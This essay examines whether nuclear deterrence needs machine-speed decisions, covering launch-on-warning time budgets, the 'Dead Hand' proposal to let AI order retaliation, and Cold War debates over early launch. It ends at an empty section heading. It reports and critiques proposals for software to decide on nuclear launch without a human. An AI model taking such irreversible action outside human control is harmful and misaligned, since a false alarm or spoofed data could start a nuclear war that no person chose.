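# Does Strategic Deterrence Require Machine-Speed Decisions?

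## What nuclear deterrence needs, and how the minutes are spent

Strategic deterrence means preventing a nuclear attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. The threat deters only if the victim could still carry it out, and since the arrival of ballistic missiles this has depended partly on time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Some strategists argue that faster weapons, and adversaries' use of artificial intelligence (AI), now leave leaders too few minutes to order retaliation. They conclude that software will have to make the decision or deterrence will fail. Others answer that deterrence rests on forces and command links that survive an attack, and that a country with both can let people wait before deciding.

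The debate is about scenarios like the one in The Japan Times (2017), in which a military officer wakes the president at 3 a.m. to report that Russia has just launched 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that will land in 30 minutes or less. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying how the United States would order a nuclear strike, estimated that the president would have at most ten of those minutes to decide whether to fire the American land-based missiles. The rest would go to finding out what is happening and launching the missiles.

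### Which weapons are short of time

A first strike is the opening nuclear attack, and a second strike is nuclear retaliation by the country that suffered it. An attacker who wants to escape retaliation will aim first at the other side's nuclear weapons and command system, which specialists call a counterforce strike, and will attack its cities later, if at all. Survivability, the ability of weapons, leaders and communications to keep working after an attack, protects a country against such a strike. It varies greatly with the type of launcher.

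Missiles in underground silos sit at fixed points that an adversary can map. The United States has about 400 of them, all Minuteman IIIs. Missile submarines on patrol are very hard to find. Bombers stand at known airfields, but unlike ballistic missiles, they can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. American bombers do not carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, and Blair estimates that loading them takes 12 to 24 hours. Some countries also put missiles on trucks, which can leave their bases and scatter in a crisis.

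*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by the US Congress, concluded that a weapon puts its owner under pressure to fire when there is warning of a threat to it, it cannot be moved to safety, and it can be launched before the attack arrives. Submarines don't meet the first condition because an enemy cannot find them to threaten them. Bombers can usually be moved to safety. Silo missiles meet all three conditions, so much of the argument about decision time is about them.

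Deterrence also depends on nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, the sensors, people, procedures and links that carry warnings up to the leader and orders down to the crews. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the American system from end to end. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the air defense command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces, and to a war room in the Pentagon. Five radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, then search for the missiles themselves and can detect an ICBM roughly ten minutes after launch. Radar and infrared work on different physical principles, so a fault that causes an error in one should not cause an error in the other. If an attack destroys the fixed command centers, aircraft can take over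 their work, and one type can send the launch command to the Minuteman missiles from the air.

A president who doubted that these links would survive might feel pressed to send an order early even if most of the weapons were safe. Chambers and colleagues combine the two dangers into one case, in which a country fires its weapons before it loses them or the ability to command them. They call it the most dangerous situation they studied, and the least likely. But they expect a president to have hours or days to decide after a limited nuclear attack in a regional war.

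### Three moments to retaliate

A country can retaliate at three moments. It can launch on warning, after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. It can launch under attack, after the first warheads have exploded but while others are still arriving. Or it can ride out the whole attack and decide afterwards.

The middle option comes from Soviet practice. The National Security Archive (2019), a private group that collects declassified records, describes how Soviet planners at first ruled out launching on warning because their warning systems were not good enough. By the early 1980s they had hardened some silos against nuclear explosions, and launching from under attack became more plausible. Pavel Podvig, a historian of the Soviet forces, told the Archive that the missiles could launch two and a half to three minutes after withstanding a strike.

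American usage does not distinguish between the first two moments. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" as a launch after detection and before the first impact. US officials have generally preferred the second phrase, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) objects that "under attack" implies knowledge that nobody can have until a warhead goes off. Blair found one setting in which the phrase had a separate meaning, pre-delegation, where subordinates were authorized in advance to order a launch under stated conditions. Senior commanders had to wait for confirmation of an attack, and the Air Force called that delayed response a launch under attack. Chambers and colleagues found the vocabulary so muddled that they dropped both terms. The Canadian Pugwash Group, which campaigns on nuclear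 risk, proposed "launch after detonation" for the policy it favors, since what matters for false alarms is whether the launch comes before or after the first explosion. Below, "launch on warning" means any launch before the first explosion, whatever American officials call it.

The deadline depends on when a country chooses to retaliate. If it launches on warning, it has to fire its missiles before the enemy's warheads reach them. A country that rides out the attack has no such deadline, and Blair thought its decision could in theory take days or weeks. But it needs working weapons, someone with authority to use them, and a link between the two to survive the attack.

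### The time budget

For a launch on warning, the leader's share of the time is what remains after several subtractions:

**decision time = flight time − detection and assessment − conference and briefing − transmission of the order − launch and escape of the missiles**

"Escape" is there because a missile that has only just left its silo is still close enough for an incoming warhead to destroy it.

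Most of the timing figures come from Blair. In *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status*, Blair (2007) wrote that warning crews have three minutes from the first sensor data to judge whether an attack might be real. An officer at Strategic Command would then have about 30 seconds to brief the president on the attack and the possible responses. To order a launch, the president proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon war room sends out an encrypted order about 150 characters long. Two-person crews compare its codes with those in their safes, then turn their keys. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018) put the time from the president's order to missiles leaving their silos at under five minutes. Submarines need about fifteen minutes, and have that time because they are hidden. The Congressional Research Service (2024), citing Blair,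 notes that the missiles cannot be called back.

One more input is the delay before the first data arrive. The Union of Concerned Scientists allows up to three minutes after launch. For an ICBM with a flight time of 30 minutes, the sum is then

30 − 3 − 3 − 0.5 − 5 = 18.5 minutes.

For a missile from a submarine off the coast, with a flight time of 15 minutes, it is

15 − 3 − 3 − 0.5 − 5 = 3.5 minutes.

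The first answer is too generous. Blair himself estimated that the president would typically have twelve minutes to decide, and the Union of Concerned Scientists gives twelve as the maximum. Knight-Boyle reports expert estimates of less than ten. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Jeffrey Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best for the same half-hour missile flight.

Some of the gap comes from steps the sum leaves out. It allows no time for getting the president and the advisers onto a call, and Blair reported that in exercises and real incidents the advisers often failed to join in time, and sometimes none of them did. It also relies on satellite detection alone, whereas Blair included the time needed for a second source to confirm the attack. If the three minutes of assessment start only when radars detect the missiles, at about minute ten, the sum becomes 30 − 10 − 3 − 0.5 − 5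 = 11.5, close to Blair's twelve. Waiting for radar confirmation may therefore account for much of the difference between eighteen minutes and twelve.

If the satellites report the submarine missile immediately, the sum is three minutes too low, and the president would have 6.5 minutes. Blair wrote that in some high-threat situations a president might have six minutes or less.

The time from order to launch has been disputed for half a century. Analysts at the contractor McDonnell Douglas, in a 1970s study of launching on warning, were surprised to find that launch crews needed 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order. They added four more minutes for decoding messages and transmitting the launch command. Blair, who had served on a Minuteman crew in those years, told the National Security Archive that this was wrong and that the crews needed three minutes at most.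 Blair said 11 minutes may have been the standard in the late 1960s, but not afterwards. Researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, wrote in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That figure hardly conflicts with Blair's five minutes, because it includes the missiles' climb after they left their silos.

Putting each figure into the same sum, with everything else unchanged, gives the following minutes for the president:

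| From the president's order to launch | ICBM, satellite warning only | ICBM, after radar confirmation | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair, 5 minutes (missiles leave their silos) | 18.5 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| RAND, 7 minutes (missiles at high altitude) | 16.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| McDonnell Douglas, 15 minutes | 8.5 | 1.5 | none |

All of these are upper limits on the president's time, because the table allows none for gathering the conference. For the same attack, they range from a minute and a half to more than eighteen minutes, depending on whose launch time one accepts and whether one waits for the radars.

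The 11 minutes also had little to do with how fast a crew could work. According to the McDonnell Douglas analysts, the figure had once been six, and the Air Force lengthened it so that no crew would try to launch before all the others had finished preparing. Some of the time budget therefore depends on rules that a government can change. Assessment time can vary too. In the two major American false alarms, the warning crews took eight minutes instead of three, and Blair says their superiors removed them from duty for taking that long.

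Missile flight time depends on the target. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast could hit Washington and the main communication links long before ICBMs from Russia reached the silos, so the order would have to go out before the links failed. A 1981 Pentagon report examined such a case, assuming three and a half minutes between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on the command system. It found that no combination of equipment and procedure could assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. In terms of time alone, software has the most to offer here, because a machine needs no conference or briefing. Whether weapons developed since then have made such cases more common, and whether such an attack would really prevent retaliation, are separate questions.

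### Three jobs for a machine

Chambers and colleagues divide any decision to use nuclear weapons into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and weighing courses of action, and directing the force. The leader's choice comes between the second and third. Arguments about AI are clearer when they specify whether the machine would detect an attack, recommend a response, or decide on one.

Machines already do much of the detecting. Satellites and their ground stations pick out possible launches, and people assess them. Blair wrote that space launches, missile tests, wildfires, sunlight reflected from clouds and other events trigger this process almost every day. Software that sorted these events faster, or with fewer mistakes, would reduce the first subtraction from the time budget.

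People still do most of the recommending, largely in advance. The president's briefcase contains prepared strike options that planners at Strategic Command keep up to date. A former aide to President Clinton compared the list to a breakfast menu at Denny's. Carrying out one of these options takes minutes, while devising a new one in a crisis could take hours or days. Chambers and colleagues recommend better tools for showing a president the situation, so that explaining it takes less time. Software that drafted and compared options would also save time on the conference and the briefing.

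A machine-speed decision is a choice of response that software makes and orders without waiting for a person. In the United States, only the president has the authority to make that choice. Better detection and recommendations would give the president more time to think. Letting software decide would make that time unnecessary and remove the only step at which a person can reject a convincing warning.

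In practice, a recommendation can amount to a decision. Blair described the existing procedure as "quasi-automatic", going to war by checklist, and a president who hears one recommended option in a 30-second briefing may have little to do except agree. Chambers and colleagues reject that description, arguing that launch is not the default and that a president can always decline to launch and keep gathering information. They concede that in the worst case the president would have only a few minutes.

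Few people object in principle to better sensors or clearer briefings, so the dispute is mainly about the third job, making the decision. Some strategists would give it to software, at least as a last resort. Others want a president to decide, but quickly enough to save the silo missiles. Another group would have the president wait until the attack is over, which makes most of the time budget irrelevant. A fourth would welcome AI for the first two jobs, provided it is never given the third.

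## The case for automating the response

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) is the best-known proposal to let software order nuclear retaliation. "Dead Hand" is the nickname of Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending a launch order after an attack had killed the leadership. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin both taught courses on nuclear deterrence and command for the US Air Force, and McGiffin, a retired colonel, had spent 17 years working with nuclear forces.

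Their argument has four steps:

1. Deterrence works only while an adversary believes that the United States can detect an attack, decide on a response and direct its forces to carry it out.
2. New Russian and Chinese weapons are shrinking the time for all of this.
3. A president may have six minutes at most to decide, which may be too little to make a considered choice and send the order.
4. So the president may have to approve responses in advance and leave AI to detect the attack, choose among them and order the launch.

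The advocates of automation accept that leaders had less time to respond even before the newest weapons. Missiles had already cut the warning from the hours a Soviet bomber would have needed, and American officials stayed confident that they could act in time. The advocates now worry that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could open an attack by knocking out key parts of the command system. They distinguish the "thick line", the full set of peacetime communications, from the "thin line", the reduced set that should still work after an attack. If both failed before the president gave an order, retaliation might never come.

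The argument is strongest when it is about what the adversary believes. An enemy who thought a surprise attack could kill or paralyze the president might be tempted to try one, even if most American weapons would survive it. If software could order the response without the president, such an attack would no longer prevent it.

The article uses the six-minute figure inconsistently. It first gives six minutes as the flight time of a hypersonic cruise missile, quoting an engineer at RAND, and later as the president's time to decide, with no calculation. Both cannot be true of the same attack. On Blair's figures, it takes eight minutes to assess the warning and get the missiles out of their silos, so a six-minute flight would leave the president no time to decide. Automating the decision would hardly help unless software also replaced the launch crews, because the launch alone would take five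 of the six minutes. Six minutes to decide is closer to what the president would have if a submarine near the coast launched a ballistic missile, which is a Cold War threat.

### What the software would do

The existing process is detect, decide, direct. Under the proposal, the president would decide first, approving a response to each kind of attack before any crisis. AI would then monitor the sensor data, assess whether an attack was under way, select the approved response that fitted it and send the order. This amounts to pre-delegation to software instead of a subordinate commander.

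Lowther and McGiffin say their proposed system would go well beyond Perimeter. They describe the Soviet system as a "dead man" switch for the exceptional case in which leaders feared losing command of their forces. Their own system would assess the incoming threat and choose the response itself. Field (2019) pointed out in *Strangelove redux* that such a system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before launching. It could therefore launch on warning.

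They are less sure of the technology than their title suggests. They note that AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing it over and over, and that nuclear war allows no such practice. A system that learns for itself may therefore be much harder to design than one that makes a limited choice among planned options. They think AI is perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and match it to a plan, but expect this to ease the time problem only "to a small degree". They go further and propose replacing the president's decision because of the six-minute limit.

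### The alternatives they weighed

Lowther and McGiffin present automation as one of four options. Another is a much stronger second-strike force, which would let the United States absorb a surprise attack and then choose its response. They say absorbing the attack would mean the deaths of many Americans, the possible loss of the country's leaders, and damage to both the arsenal and the command system. Building the force would also mean rewriting a modernization plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years, for example by putting new missiles on trucks and trains instead of in silos. But they concede that such a force could deter an adversary by convincing it that its new weapons did not make a first strike worth the risk.

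Under a policy of preemption, the United States would use better intelligence to spot preparations for an attack, and the president would strike before the enemy launched. They call this "antithetical to American values" but preferable to the destruction of American society.

The United States could also put its adversaries in equal danger by placing cruise missiles or intermediate-range missiles near their borders and coasts. The hope is that leaders who are just as short of time will agree to limits, which is how the paper explains the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The paper admits that the fear of surprise attack could be destabilizing, and that if one power, such as China, refused to take part, the result would be a race for first-strike dominance.

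They also write that AI's failures are numerous and that experts' fears of losing control of it deserve to be taken seriously. They conclude that whether the country builds an AI-based system or takes another path "is not our primary concern". Their main complaint is that the existing plan replaces old equipment without giving the president more time.

Field nevertheless thought they clearly favored the AI option, and the article gives some grounds for that. It says near the start that the United States may need an automated system, and it presents AI last, after describing the drawbacks of the other three approaches, as the one that could overcome the problem.

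### The 2019 exchange

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, published the most direct rebuttal, *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), a month later. He argued that the new Russian weapons had changed little. A hypersonic glider is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long distance, so it would give the president more warning, and cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington had been a problem for decades.

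O'Brien also argued that automation would be a mistake even if leaders did have less time to decide. Before a crisis, an adversary has every reason to feed false data to American sensors. Once a conventional war began, it might destroy some of those sensors and the networks that carry their data. Both players in Go can see every stone, but a nuclear command system might be unable to distinguish a radar that had broken down from one that had been bombed. If software treated missing data as a sign of attack, it could start a war by mistake. O'Brien saw no reason to think that software built to disregard such gaps would solve the problem any better than people do.

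Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later served in the Pentagon, told Field that no country had ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so an early-warning algorithm would have to learn entirely from simulated data. Lowther and McGiffin themselves make a similar point about practice.

In October, Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had turned the article into a straw man. Lowther said its provocative title was meant to draw attention to a neglected subject, and AI was only one of its four options. Lowther also thought critics held AI to a standard of perfection that nobody applies to people, who make mistakes under stress and in groups. Lowther credited layers of safeguards with preventing nuclear accidents and thought an AI system would need them too. Lowther added that the limits of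 AI in 2019 might not last ten years, and that the United States might have to automate if Russia and China did.

Lowther was right that the technology would improve. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, oppose automated launch for NATO countries, but they write that recent advances could easily make it seem technically credible. Better software still has no real nuclear attacks to learn from. The point about layers also counts partly against the proposal. Independent sensors could check one another at machine speed, but a person who doubts what they all report is also a layer, and that person needs time.

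O'Brien preferred cheaper and more familiar remedies, including mobile command posts, duplicate equipment, and aerial refueling for the president's aircraft. O'Brien also favored the "letter of last resort", a British practice in which the prime minister leaves sealed instructions aboard each missile submarine in case an attack destroys the government. Like Lowther and McGiffin's scheme, the letter records a leader's decision in advance, but a person opens it after the attack, when a false alarm is no longer possible.

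### Who supports it now

The two men returned to the subject in March 2024 with "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever," published in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that ran the original article. In *AI in NC3*, a later podcast episode from the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, they discussed whether a risk assessment model like those used for civilian nuclear power could be applied to AI in nuclear command. The Air Force's Air University reposted the 2019 article on its website, with a notice that the views were the authors' own.

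Lowther and McGiffin's premise that decision time is shrinking is more widely accepted than their proposal to automate the response. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, from June 2026, finds that the time for a deliberate human decision is the shortest since the Cold War, and attributes this to Russian hypersonic and anti-satellite weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that a country afraid of losing its leaders to an attack by a stronger nuclear power might automate for the reasons Lowther and McGiffin gave, but they advise NATO countries against it because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and excessive trust in machines. They recommend stronger second-strike forces instead.

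It is hard to find a serving American official who publicly supports automated retaliation. Officials have instead asked for faster missile defense. A defense official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that in January 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked the AI company Anthropic whether the military could use its Claude model to help shoot down an ICBM. SecurityWeek reported that Michael gave a similar example on a podcast, where he imagined having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He considered autonomy low-risk in that case because the system would be in space and only trying to hit an incoming weapon. That reasoning does not apply to retaliation, because a retaliatory strike launched on a false alarm would start a nuclear war, not just waste an interceptor.

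Other official statements suggest little support for automated launch. According to Futurism, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. Admiral Rich Correll, who took over Strategic Command in December 2025, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in writing that the factors behind any advice to use strategic forces would depend on the "unique circumstances." That position is hard to reconcile with letting software apply a response chosen months earlier.

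Of the four options from 2019, preemption has the clearest parallel in current American plans. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reported that the general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, has said "left of launch" attacks will be a core part of it. These are cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes that stop a missile before it takes off. The parallel is only partial because Lowther and McGiffin meant a nuclear first strike.

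Even some people who want more AI in nuclear planning reject automated launch. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, thinks that AI could help leaders understand how a conflict might escalate, but that responsible countries cannot hand a computer the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep that decision, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus behind that position. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, argues in New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* that the promise was easy to make because leaders would hardly want to give a computer this power, though he concedes that Perimeter is a counterexample.

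### Does automation follow?

Even if the first three steps are correct and a president has six minutes or less, automation follows only if the United States must order its retaliation before the attack lands. Lowther and McGiffin concede that a stronger second strike could deter without meeting that deadline. Horowitz likewise told Field that a country that can always retaliate can probably absorb some changes in the speed of attack. The case for automation therefore depends on Lowther and McGiffin's reasons for rejecting a stronger second strike, preemption and equal danger.

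The most emotive of those reasons is the number of Americans who would die in a first strike. But if deterrence fails, the country would suffer that strike whether or not retaliation were automated, because retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight. At most, it might destroy some weapons that the enemy had not yet fired.

The objection about cost is incomplete. The $494 billion is the price of the existing plan, and the objection includes no estimate for either mobile missiles or an AI command system. It also lacks an explanation of why a stronger second strike would need mobile missiles when the United States already keeps missile submarines at sea.

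The remaining danger is that an attack would kill the leaders or cut the links to the surviving weapons. Automation has an advantage here because software could send the order while the links still worked. But it would first have to detect the attack, and several of the weapons that worry Lowther and McGiffin are dangerous because they are hard to detect. If a stealthy cruise missile reached a command center undetected, even software that decides in a second would have had no warning to act on. Faster decisions therefore help most against an attack that is quick and easy to detect.

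The argument therefore depends on several questions of fact. The first is whether new weapons have shortened the time between the first warning and the loss of the command system. The second is whether an attacker could destroy the submarines, or cut every link to them, so that a president who waited would have no forces left to command. If an attacker couldn't, the case for automation fails even if there is no warning time. If an attacker could, giving surviving commanders the authority to launch in advance of a crisis might still make automation unnecessary. It also matters how often software would mistake a false alarm for an attack, and whether an adversary who knew about the system would be more cautious or would build one too.

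## The case for launching quickly on a human order

Decades before anyone proposed giving the decision to software, American officials argued over whether a president should fire the silo missiles before an incoming attack reached them. Like the advocates of automation, supporters of a quick launch worry that the country could lose part of its force by waiting, but they would leave the order to a person. Much of the argument took place in secret, and most of what is known about it comes from records that the National Security Archive first published in 2001 and added to in 2019. Several of the opponents granted that the option might discourage an attack but objected to using it or depending on it.

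### Empty silos

The case for launching quickly is about as old as the missiles. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor who advised the White House on science, briefed President Eisenhower on missile warning. Wiesner expected little from missile defense, but he said that if infrared sensors could detect Soviet missiles as they took off, the United States would have time to ready its own missiles and fire them "before they are destroyed."

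An attacker that expects a quick launch has less reason to strike, because its warheads would hit empty silos while the missiles from those silos flew toward its own territory. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, made this argument in the early 1970s, when new satellites and radars were making a quick launch feasible. He thought the Soviets would notice that Minuteman missiles could get "off the ground in time", and that this could deter them from striking first.

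Perez also thought launching on warning would give the president more choice than riding out an attack and responding with whatever weapons survived. The president could fit the response to the attack, for example by firing 200 to 300 Minutemen at military targets away from cities. Perez added that he was "not advocating" the policy, and the Archive doubts that a strike of that size would have kept the war limited.

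Harold Brown, a physicist who had been secretary of the Air Force, made a similar case in 1970 while serving on the American arms control delegation. The Soviets were building a large missile, the SS-9, which might soon carry several warheads that could each hit a different silo. Brown thought the ability to launch on "unambiguous" warning would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive". He conceded that it was not a "sure tactic" and did not necessarily want it as a doctrine. His view mattered later because he was secretary of defense when the option entered the war plan.

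Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised several administrations, argued publicly in 1979 that launching under attack could strengthen deterrence. In the title of his article, he presented it as a possible remedy for the vulnerability of Minuteman. It was cheap because it needed only the silos, missiles and satellites that the country already had. The Pentagon's alternative was to shuttle 200 new MX missiles among 5,000 shelters along 8,000 miles of special road, according to *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024). Von Hippel, a physicist who opposes launching under attack, calls its low cost its primary advantage.

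The low cost also appealed to people who wanted fewer weapons. In 1969 opponents of missile defense, apparently including Senator Albert Gore Sr., suggested launching on warning to protect Minuteman missiles without interceptors. The Nixon White House prepared to tell newspaper columnists that the idea was "dangerous and irresponsible", because warning sensors gave so many false reports.

The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had a more technical reason for wanting speed. In 1968 its planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads over the silos to stop the Minuteman missiles from launching. They judged firing on warning to be "the best military answer", but "politically unacceptable" for the time being. They expected the objections to fade as warning systems improved, and noted that a quick launch would also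 require new safety rules and crew checklists.

### The early objections

In 1960, a planning board of the National Security Council pointed out that missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled. The board thought it "essential" to avoid firing missiles on a false warning, and doubted that any planned warning system would be reliable enough. According to the Archive's 2001 edition of the records, the board wanted a dependable alarm that would report actual nuclear explosions on American soil.

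Gerard Smith, who then ran the State Department's planning staff, raised a different objection that year. NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, wanted a new missile force in Europe that could survive an attack and also be ready to react two to five minutes after a warning. Smith thought these demands were inconsistent, because missiles that could survive an attack shouldn't need to react instantly.

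Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, reportedly applied the same reasoning to the silos. General Bernard Schriever told him that a proposed warning satellite would let the United States launch on warning. A witness remembered McNamara replying furiously that the country would never do so while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure enough would survive. In August 1962 McNamara decided against deploying the satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important.

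McNamara's record is not entirely consistent. In November 1961 he assured a senator that 15 minutes of warning would be enough to consult the president, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the early Atlas missiles. But he may have been describing what the forces could do without wanting them to do it.

Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, was less confident that the silos would protect the missiles. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes his later fear that the Soviets could destroy the whole Minuteman force and that a president would then back down to save American cities. In 1970 he saw three ways to respond: acquire a first-strike capability, launch on warning, or move all the missiles to sea. He called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis because of the risk of a false alarm, but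 thought the country might "be forced" into it. His difficulty was that the option would also seem most necessary in a crisis, when a real attack is most likely.

K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, doubted Brown's claim about deterrence for a related reason. He thought a launch-on-warning capability might encourage either side to act rashly in a crisis.

Gerard Smith returned to the subject in 1970 as the chief American negotiator in the strategic arms talks. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, had said that new warning systems would let governments launch their missiles before an enemy's strike landed. Smith asked whether anyone should fire missiles "solely on the possibly fallible reading of signals" from such systems. The senior Soviet officer present, General Ogarkov, was annoyed and told an American general that a military man ought to know the answer.

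Smith accepted that Soviet uncertainty about American plans had "some deterrent value." But he thought it riskier for Moscow to believe, wrongly, that the United States had a policy of launching on warning. So he quoted to the Soviets Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird's statement that he hoped no administration would ever adopt such a strategy.

### Keeping Moscow guessing

Five years later, President Ford's advisers took the opposite approach. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1975) for December 22, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, briefed the council on how many American missiles would survive a surprise attack. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, pointed out that Colby's figures assumed the United States would not launch on warning. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, could not safely assume that, and even if it proved correct, the United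 States would still have about 150 Minutemen and most of its submarine missiles and bombers.

Fred Iklé, who ran the government's arms control agency, objected that a launch-on-warning posture could be "accident-prone". Kissinger answered that the government could design its command system to guard against launches on warning, but should never say in public that it had no plans for them. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it had been policy for years to give the Soviets no assurances. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, wanted to keep the ambiguity forever. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, thought it did the United States no harm to "appear irrational" to the Soviets on this point. Only Colby sounded doubtful, remarking that it could be a problem.

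Kissinger also said that the United States would never launch without the president's authority. This only partly answered Iklé, since it would keep a crew from launching on its own, but a president could still believe a false alarm. Iklé remained opposed, and in June 1980 he published "The Growing Risk of War by Accident" in the Washington Post.

Two months before the meeting, Builder, Kephart and Laupa had proposed a similar compromise in *The U.S. ICBM Force* (1975), the RAND report that estimated Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude seven minutes after the president's decision. They wanted the United States to develop the technical ability to launch early, so that no adversary would dare assume it couldn't. But they advised against announcing a policy of launching early, because the public would see it as dangerous.

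They also wanted the president to have more than a satellite warning, and asked whether a launch should wait for confirmed reports of nuclear explosions on American soil. They did not think saving the ICBMs was important enough to justify committing the country to an early launch.

President Reagan adopted the same position in a secret 1981 directive, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy*, usually known as NSDD 13. It would remain American policy "not to rely on" firing weapons irrevocably on warning of a Soviet missile attack, but the directive also required leaving Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about what the United States would do. It did require the country to be ready to launch bombers on warning, because they could be recalled.

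In principle, uncertainty can deter an attack even if the country has no real commitment to launching quickly. Someone planning to destroy a thousand silos has to consider the chance that they will be empty, and even a modest chance might be enough to deter the attack. But the defender must be able to launch in time, and the attacker must believe that it can. If Soviet planners had concluded that the American launch procedure took longer than their missiles' flight, ambiguous statements from Washington would have made little difference.

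The Ford administration considered a demonstration to remove that doubt. The Air Force would launch a Minuteman from Vandenberg, its test base in California, in response to a satellite warning. A Pentagon memorandum supported the idea as a way to "add credibility" to official claims, but warned that it might revive "emotional responses in Congress." Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth cancelled the demonstration.

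Keeping the ability to launch on warning without adopting it as policy is a problem because the forces still have to practice it. Blair recalled rehearsing launch on warning a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974, and said that "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing." Crews were therefore training for the policy while senior officials were still debating whether to adopt it. A president who had never settled the question would have first faced it in a crisis, with forces that had thoroughly rehearsed only launch on warning.

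It is also unclear how much deterrence the uncertainty added. By Colby's figures, the United States would still have had 3,000 to 4,000 missile warheads after a Soviet surprise attack, mostly on submarines. He thought 600 to 800 would be enough to kill the Soviet population. The possibility that the United States would also launch its Minuteman missiles would probably not have stopped a leader willing to accept retaliation on that scale.

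The middle view, if right, weakens the case for automation. An attacker may already fear that a president will launch in time, and software would only make the launch certain. That certainty might matter against an attack too fast for any president to answer, because an attacker who knew this would have no reason to fear a human order. Against a half-hour ICBM attack, the possibility of a human order may be enough to deter.

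### The Pentagon's 1978 study

The Carter administration examined the option more closely than its predecessors had. In *Interim Report on the PD-18 Study Modernization of the ICBM Force* (Murray 1978), Russell Murray, the assistant secretary in charge of program analysis, sent Secretary of Defense Brown a set of papers in June 1978 on what to do about the vulnerable silos. One addressed whether launching under attack could substitute for new missiles that were harder to destroy. By then the United States apparently already had an "operational" ability to launch on warning.

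The study accepted the main claim of the option's supporters, that a credible ability to launch under attack "may enhance deterrence" because it would create "great uncertainty" among Soviet leaders about a first strike. But it then considered what would happen if deterrence failed and a president had to use the tactic, and it concluded that the option was "not a viable alternative for modernizing the ICBM force."

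The shortage of time also created a constitutional problem. If communications with the president failed in those few minutes, the government would need a way to transfer decision-making authority almost immediately to a surviving official who knew what was going on. A quick launch would also require the president and every potential successor to understand the warning systems thoroughly and be prepared to decide "in very little time."

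Better equipment and more training might resolve those difficulties, but not the study's last objection. It said that a president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." On this view, the short deadline is a fault in the missile force, and the remedy is to build missiles that don't have to be launched so quickly. Lowther and McGiffin's AI option would instead keep the deadline and use AI to meet it.

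Walter Slocombe, another senior Pentagon official, took much the same position in an October 1978 paper that is still heavily censored. He thought it useful to remind the Soviets that they could not count on finding American missiles still in their silos, but he wrote that adopting launch on warning as the American strategy would be "dangerous, wrong, and ineffective."

A month later, Harold Brown sent President Carter a wider review, *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (Brown, 1978). The reviewers warned that in many situations launching under attack would "rule out a real choice by the President." They did not want a president to face a "use or lose" decision if there were alternatives, and they thought that relying on launch under attack would make accidental war more likely and a crisis with the Soviets less stable.

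The reviewers nevertheless recommended preparing a separate plan for launching the ICBMs alone under attack, because the existing plans contained no such option. Firing the missiles at their usual targets would kill so many Soviet civilians that Moscow would probably retaliate against American cities. The new plan, which they wanted ready from 1981 or 1982, would target military forces, command posts and arms production while killing as few civilians as possible. It would also target the bases from which the Soviets might attack American satellites and submarines.

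The plan was supposed to be temporary. Brown told Carter that the silos would become vulnerable in the early 1980s and stay that way for years, even if the government acted promptly to put missiles somewhere safer. Pentagon guidance issued after the review called launching under attack "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence" and said it could not replace efforts to make the missiles less vulnerable.

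### Into the war plan

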